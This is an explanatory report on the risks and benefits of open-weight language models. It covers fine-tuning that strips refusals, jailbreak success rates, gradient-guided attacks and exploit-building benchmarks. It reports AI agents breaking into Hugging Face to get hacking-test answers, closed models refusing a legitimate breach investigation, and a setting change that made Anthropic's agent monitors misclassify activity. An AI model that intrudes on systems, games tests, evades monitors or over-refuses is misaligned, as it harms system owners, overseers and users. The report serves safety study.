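Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

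The researchers first produced a copy that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used puzzles from hacking competitions. They did not release any of these copies.

One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The questions in the other biology tests are mostly harmless, and the released model rarely refused them. The retrained copy's gains on those tests came from browsing and added skill, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

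The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a closed model, a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusal training. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

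Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The retrained copy's gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and the copy scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each.

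OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions these tests were meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model had not reached that threshold. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

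The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. With the same retraining, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to the capabilities already available. The worst-case estimate is less reliable. A more patient attacker might have done better, because the training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

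Wallace and colleagues themselves point out another weakness in judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points higher than the best existing one, each can reasonably call its own step small, but together they raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well. Their reassuring results on hacking apply only to 2025 models. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own.

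Testing of this kind was rare at the time. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues now argue that developers should set more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't add controls once the weights are public. A leading open-weight developer helped write that recommendation.

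### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals will not give an attacker information the model never learned. The attacker would have to train the model on the missing material, which takes suitable data and computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different versions of the same data. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

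Models can gain points on WMDP by guessing, so the researchers made two harder versions of its biology section. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in the second version the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

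The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the other safeguards in the study, but it left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged.

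The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying biology texts cost more than $200,000, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous material, which would probably be harder to collect.

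It is less clear how well filtering works on large models. O'Brien's models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed individual words and passages instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It also warned that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses.

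Results from gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for that model but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After Wallace and colleagues trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because about half of that data remained and the two models may have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer builds the filter. This is hard to check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

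### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. The details of how a particular virus spreads may appear in only a few papers, and a model trained without those papers probably can't infer the details from the rest of its training data. Filtering seems to work much less well on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text.

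Hacking relies heavily on skills used in ordinary programming. Writing an exploit requires understanding unfamiliar code, noticing where it mishandles memory, and testing until the result works. Repairing the flaw requires much the same. A filter strict enough to remove these skills would also make the model worse at programming and at defence. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of filtering.

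Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot saw the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model of late 2026, rise steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

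Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It compared versions with and without the cuts on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open-weight models.

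| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

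Part of the reason may be that Moonshot filtered late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever security knowledge K3 had was in the weights from the start. General programming skill is probably the larger reason. The gpt-oss study supports this, since extra hacking practice barely helped a model whose main weaknesses were general. If hacking ability comes mostly from general skill, adding or removing security data should matter less than making the model a better programmer.

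Moonshot's goal was limited. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the released model scores below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. The filter therefore seems to have kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open-weight models. It did little to limit attackers, who could already get DeepSeek's higher-scoring model.

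The cuts also affect defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but those organisations receive the weaker version too. Anthropic can give Mythos to a vetted penetration tester and Fable to everyone else, whereas a filter built into public weights applies to every user.

### What a filtered model can learn from documents supplied later

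Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular paper's abstract. When they included the abstract with the question, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A user could supply such a document, or the model could find it with a search tool.

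O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the document, a person can too, so the model adds little. That is convincing for an expert who would understand the document anyway. But a beginner may need the model to explain the document or combine it with others, and the experiment did not test how much that would help.

The researchers also tried circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects. It made the models worse at using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text.

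In hacking tasks, the model is often given the source code of the program it is attacking. Moonshot's test supplied this code, and an attacker who targets open-source software can supply it too. The model then needs less stored knowledge of particular flaws and relies more on its ability to read code, a skill Moonshot deliberately kept.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter its training data and then give trusted users access to a separate library of dual-use documents. With open weights, nobody controls which documents users give the model. A vaccine researcher could recover some of what the filter removed by giving the model her own papers, but anyone else who has those papers could do the same.

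## When a filter blocks a task, does an open-weight model do it better?

Since late August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model has probably been better at building exploits than the model that answers blocked requests. If a member of the public asks Claude Fable for an exploit, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and GLM-5.3 scores higher than Opus 4.8 on exploit-building tests. GLM-5.3 has no such advantage on tasks that Fable does itself. There is too little evidence to say whether an open-weight model does better on blocked biology tasks.

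### Comparing the models by date

Release dates give a rough way to predict which model will be stronger. If the fallback was the best closed model when it came out, an open-weight model overtakes it once the fallback's age exceeds the lag between open-weight and closed models. For example, if the fallback is nine months old and the lag is six months, the open-weight model matches a closed model released three months after the fallback.

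Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Barry puts the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which means late January or February, counting back from the release of the weights. Opus 4.8 is newer, since Opus 4.6 came out in February and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* names Opus 4.8 as the fallback at Fable's launch on 9 June. Judging by release dates, Opus 4.8 should therefore be stronger than GLM-5.3.

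The published scores suggest the opposite. Anthropic measured the Opus scores in the table and Z.ai measured its own model's, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 78.1% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 40% | 54.4% |

Two companies ran these tests, so small differences mean little, but a 14-point lead on ExploitBench is fairly large. The lead may be larger for Fable's users, because Opus 4.8 got its score without safeguards.

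Release dates are misleading here because Opus 4.8 was probably never the best closed model at hacking. Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April. A better rule uses the date when closed models first reached the fallback's level. For a second-tier model, that date is earlier than its release date, so open-weight models overtake it sooner than its age suggests.

A fallback also ages while the developer keeps it. Opus 4.8 will be at least seven months old on 9 January 2027. If Fable still falls back to it then, and the lag in cybersecurity is still six to seven months, even the simple rule will favour the open-weight model.

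### When the fallback refuses too

An open-weight model can also be the better choice while it is still the weaker model, because the fallback has filters of its own. Let *f* be the fallback's success rate on the tasks it attempts, *q* the share of tasks its own safeguards block, and *C* the open-weight model's success rate. If the open-weight model refuses nothing, it does better when

*C* > (1 − *q*) × *f*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *C*/*f*.

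In a test by Graphistry, a company that sells software for security investigations, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, while a Claude Opus model running in Graphistry's own software solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. At those rates, GLM-5.2 would solve more tasks than Opus if filters blocked more than a fifth (1 − 28/35 = 0.2) of the tasks that Opus could otherwise attempt. The two models ran in different software, which probably accounts for some of Opus's lead.

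Refusals can be much more frequent than that. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, and the model refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one benchmark unfinished. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on this work, so a user with those tasks would have got more from GLM-5.2. But SaferAI chose the tasks because they were risky, so its result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 refuses a professional's everyday requests. Opus 4.7 is also one version older than Fable's fallback.

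Open-weight models sometimes refuse tasks. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined narrow cyber tasks, mostly ones that required working out how a compiled program works, but asking again a few times got an answer. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

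In July, both Fable and its fallback refused to help a company investigate a break-in. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, found that an AI agent had entered its systems and stolen credentials. Its security team wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the closed models it tried blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruders as OpenAI models trying to get the answers to a hacking test.

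The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Within hours, the team had a timeline of the attack, a list of the stolen credentials and a way to tell real damage from decoys. It says this work would usually take days. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, and it published no comparison of the quality of the analysis. But the closed models produced no analysis, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to match their usual quality to be useful. Vetted access to a closed model might have worked too, but a company under attack can't wait for approval. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

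### Finding flaws in source code

The most detailed side-by-side test comes from Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models in the company's own software, changing only the model. Each model searched the source code of Fider, a web application for collecting customer feedback. The goal was to rediscover 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had already fixed. The fixes came out after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the models had no internet access, so they could not look up the answers.

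Hacktron's overall score gives more weight to serious flaws. The published results fit a scheme of five points for a critical flaw, three for a high-severity one and one for a medium one.

| Model | Weights | Flaws found (of 15) | Critical or high (of 7) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 11 | 7 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 11 | 6 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 9 | 6 | 77% |
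| DeepSeek V4 | Open | 8 | 6 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 | Open | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 3 | 2 | 20% |

Opus 4.8 finished behind two open-weight models and well behind Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a cheaper Anthropic line, which is odd if the test measured only ability. Pedhapati and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that Opus's safeguards interfered or that its longer reasoning led it to reject real findings. In the formula above, interference from safeguards would mean a high *q*, and rejecting real findings would mean a low *f*.

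A difference of one or two flaws out of 15, in a single small application, could easily be chance. The result also conflicts with government tests, in which GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, two versions older than Opus 4.8. Hacktron also sells the software it used, so it benefits from reporting that GPT-5.5 scored 89% in that software and 49% in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. This interest is less likely to have biased its ranking of models within the same software, although the software may suit some models better.

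The top three models in the table are all closed. One of the critical flaws let an attacker take over an account without signing in, by sending a value that the server should have set itself. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found this flaw, but no open-weight model did. If Fable blocks a request, the user can therefore try another company's closed model before downloading an open-weight one, provided that company's filters allow the work.

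Hacktron's comparison with Opus 4.8 also matters less than it did, because Fable may now search source code for flaws itself. Fable is probably better at this than GLM-5.3, since Mythos 5 was already about level with GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and two newer versions have come out.

For some simple tasks, the choice of model hardly matters. After Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, Anthropic gave the same task to eight weaker models. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If Fable blocks a task like this, the user loses nothing by getting the fallback model instead, unless that model also refuses.

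### Building exploits and attacking networks

Open-weight models have their clearest advantage in turning a known flaw into a complete exploit. Fable blocks this work, and Opus 4.8 rarely finished an exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a harder version of the problem. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from that code to the flaws and built exploits for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The exploits could have let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded the attacker's web page. Nobody has published the same experiment with Opus 4.8, but it is unlikely to do as well, given its results in Anthropic's easier test.

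The advantage is recent. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts, but it never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws.

Attacks on whole networks are still difficult for open-weight models. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards turned off, so that average shows what a vetted user might achieve but a member of the public could not.

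GLM-5.3 is better at carrying out attacks than earlier open-weight models, but it isn't reliable. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, found new routes when one failed, and repaired its own scripts. A blocked user probably couldn't complete the other ten with either GLM-5.3 or Opus 4.8, since Opus 4.8 is weak at finishing exploits and may refuse anyway.

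Irregular also found that scores for finding flaws can partly reflect a model's memory of the code. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 used its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Comparing the altered program with the remembered one can reveal the planted flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models rely on memory in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3. But a company's private software isn't in any model's training data, so both GLM-5.3 and closed models may do worse on it than on open-source projects.

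### Biology and other blocked subjects

Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, a stronger fallback than Opus 4.8. Most of these blocks are probably deliberate, because Anthropic reports that biology is among the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. Opus 5 then applies its own checks. According to its help page, these affect only a narrow set of higher-risk requests, but a virologist's or toxicologist's work may fall within that set.

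No one has published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology, so a comparison by dates has to use general ability. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months for early 2026. Opus 5, the fallback model, was already answering blocked biology questions in early August, making it at least four months old by early December. Its age is about equal to the lag, so which model is better depends on the measure. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than any closed model publicly available before September, including Opus 5. On private tests, where open-weight models have trailed by eight to ten months, Opus 5 would be clearly ahead.

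SaferAI's evaluation comes closest to a direct test, but it compared older models. The large refusal studies in biology counted whether models answered, but an answer about protein design can still be wrong. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench figures measure accuracy, but they compare only Anthropic's own models. A useful test would give Opus 5 and a current open-weight model the same routine research tasks, count refusals as failures, and have biologists check the results. Until someone runs such a test, biologists can only try both models on their own work.

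Even less is known about Fable's restriction on AI development. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high general scores suggest that it could be a reasonable substitute for an Opus model for this work, but nobody appears to have tested it on the tasks that Fable blocks.

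## What do the weights allow besides unfiltered answers?

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, study its inner workings, keep using the same version for years and run it where nobody else sees the data. These uses can matter even to people whose requests a closed model would answer. They take skill and computing power, however. Developers of closed models also offer partial substitutes, including inside access for safety evaluators.

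### Retraining on private data

Suppose a hospital wants a model to assign billing codes to doctors' notes. It has years of notes and the codes its staff chose for them, so it downloads a model and fine-tunes it on those pairs. The model predicts a code for each note, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct code more likely. After many rounds, the model has learned the hospital's own abbreviations and habits, which don't appear in any public text.

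Fine-tuning pays only if it adds more than the open-weight model lacked. If it adds *g* to the open-weight model's success rate *C*, the hospital does better than with a closed model, whose success rate is *B*, when

*g* > *B* − *C*.

If, hypothetically, the closed model's rate is 80% and the open-weight model's is 72%, a 12-point gain from fine-tuning puts the hospital's model 4 points ahead. If closed models improve by 8 points a year on this task, that lead lasts six months, unless the hospital fine-tunes a newer model. The hospital should also test the closed model with a few dozen coded notes in the prompt, since that may raise its rate without any training.

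The computing needed to retrain a small model can be cheap. The longest retraining run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Good training data can cost far more.

Results from fine-tuning are mixed. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss did not make it better overall than the closed model o3 in either biology or hacking. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 more than doubled its score on the company's hacking test, but Moonshot has a leading developer's data and computing power, which few people who download a model can match.

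The licence determines what people may do with the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies modify the model and sell what they make (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*).

### Running the same model years later

A provider can change a closed model without changing its name. When SecureBio retested GPT-5.5 in July 2026, for example, the model refused fewer dangerous questions than it had in May. A researcher who repeated the May experiment in July would have got a different result even if both experiments had been done correctly.

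Downloaded weights stay the same, so researchers can repeat a test on the same model years later. The study of student cyber-defence teams tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Anyone with the Llama file can send it the same prompts in 2030, but they can repeat the rest of the study only if Anthropic and OpenAI still offer the other two models. Researchers can also confirm that they have identical copies of the file by comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from its contents.

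Reproducing a study takes more than the weights, because the prompts, settings and surrounding software also affect the results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's maths scores changed with the prompt, so a study that doesn't publish its prompts may be hard to repeat even with an open-weight model.

Businesses benefit from this stability too. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. When a provider retires a closed model, customers have to move to another one and retest their software on the provider's timetable. Sometimes they get no notice, as when US export controls took Fable and Mythos off the market in June. A company running its own copy of a model can keep using it for as long as it is good enough, though the company has to install any fixes itself.

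### Keeping data on one's own machines

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate its July break-in, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the attack log to an AI company. If it had used Mythos, Anthropic would have kept the data for 30 days by default.

Some customers of closed models can arrange for the provider to keep none of their data, but the data still passes through the provider's machines, and they have to trust the provider to delete it. A contract may be enough for a marketing agency, but not for an organisation that is forbidden to send its records to outsiders. Such an organisation's only realistic alternative to an open-weight model may be no model, so even a mediocre one can be a large benefit.

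Running a model privately doesn't make the data safe. Whoever runs the model has to protect the data, and even Hugging Face, a technically skilled company, had just been broken into. A small clinic might protect its patients better by using a large provider with a good security team. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up much of the privacy benefit, because the host handles the data.

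### Looking inside a model

As a model processes and generates text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Someone with the weights can record the activations, compare them across prompts, or change them and see how the answer changes, while API customers normally see only the answer.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, illustrate the value of access to a model's activations with an example about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, she can compare the answers that conservative and liberal users get, but she can try only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. With access to the activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from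 them. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, the model probably isn't adapting to their politics.

The test isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might find what a simple one missed. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect. Researchers had thoroughly explained how networks perform some simple tasks, but could not yet do the same for large models.

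Weights also make it easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail. Someone who has them can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal number would move the output towards a chosen result. An attack program uses gradients to decide which words to try next, while someone limited to queries has to rely on trial and error. Researchers used an open-weight model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on those closed models. Open weights therefore help people find flaws in closed models, though criminals can use the same method.

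Several of the safety experiments described earlier required access to model weights. Dombrowski and colleagues could not have removed the refusals from Llama 3 models through an ordinary API, and O'Brien and colleagues needed full control of their models to retrain them. Some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team also requires weights. Outside researchers can usually do such work only on open-weight models, so they can't be sure their findings apply to the strongest closed ones.

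### Are queries enough for an audit?

An audit is a structured check of a system for risks, often by outsiders. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries (black-box access) cannot audit a system rigorously. Queries can reveal a failure but can't show that there are no others. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

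They distinguish this from white-box access, which covers everything inside the model, and outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and uses it. The table simplifies their comparison of the methods each kind of access allows.

| Method | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | Yes | No |
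| Study of activations | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to find hidden abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Checks of training data and methods | No | No | Yes |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access but often little of the outside-the-box information, since many developers don't publish their training data. Publishing the weights would therefore meet only part of what Casper and colleagues ask for.

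*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it carries less risk than deeper access. It also argues that queries show how the system would behave in practice. This is an advantage because studying the model alone would miss the effect of its filters, but it holds only if the provider gives auditors and customers the same system and doesn't change it after the audit. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both allow for deeper access when the stakes are high enough.

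Casper and colleagues also explain how auditors could get deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An API could run an auditor's analysis on the model and return only the results. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

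Designing such an API is difficult because its results can reveal the weights. If an auditor knows that an activation is 2 and the API gives the activation times a weight as 1, the weight must be 0.5. With enough such results, someone could rebuild part of the model. Remote access also creates a target for thieves. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore favour having evaluators work on site, using company computers and secure rooms.

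### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first trial of on-site evaluation took place in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone with a copy of Claude's weights could not have found it, because the flaw was in the systems around the model.

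Both companies expanded such access in the autumn. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets them out. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of their terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
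| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
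| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal activity of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement comes close to what Casper and colleagues wanted on outside-the-box information. It is weaker on the model itself, because an auditor who doesn't know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) will struggle to analyse those parts. At OpenAI, Goodfire has the clearest mandate to study model internals. It will publish some findings, but the public isn't its main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

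OpenAI's terms also fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say on so much of what investigators can see.

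Time is another constraint. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

Even when evaluators have good access, the public still has to trust their conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could describe the redactions in general terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show other developers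 how to go faster. He also said this assessment was separate from the new embedded programme, so that programme may work differently.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider with only API access could not have seen the internal data behind that judgement.

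So Casper and colleagues are right that a serious audit doesn't require public weights, and on-site evaluators can examine things that the weights would never reveal. But these arrangements don't let anyone else repeat the work. A sceptical researcher can rerun a study of Llama without Meta's permission, but she needs Anthropic's permission to get comparable access to Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way of paying them.

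### What API customers get in return

The main advantage of an API is access to a better model, since open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by months. API customers can usually switch to a new model by changing the model name in their software, though they still need to test it.

API customers don't have to buy chips or employ people to keep the model running, and those savings can outweigh a higher price per request. The provider may also supply tools, such as Anthropic's code scanner Claude Security, while someone using downloaded weights would have to find or build the scanning software. A small firm with ordinary tasks and no unusual privacy needs will probably do better with the API.

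### Why developers hold back some API features

Some APIs offer part of what the weights allow, such as fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private variant of the model. This would suit a hospital that has staff to prepare data but no chips to train on, if it is allowed to share its patient notes with the provider. The hospital can't download the variant, so it loses the model if the provider withdraws the service. Providers also have reason to restrict fine-tuning, because customers could use it to undo refusal training.

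An API can also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text. These help customers spot uncertain answers and auditors search for weaknesses, but they also make distillation easier. Suppose a model gives a word a 70% chance of coming next. A rival who sees only the chosen words would need about 2,100 samples to estimate that figure with a standard error of one percentage point (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01²). An API that returns probabilities gives the exact figure in one request. A provider can slow distillation by returning probabilities for only a few likely words, or for none.

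The reasoning a model writes before its answer is even more useful to a rival, because it demonstrates how to solve a problem step by step. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore usually show customers only a summary, and Anthropic also blocks attempts to extract the full text. But honest users get only the summary too, so a programmer can't see exactly where a long calculation went wrong, and a safety researcher may miss signs of deception. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read everything it writes.

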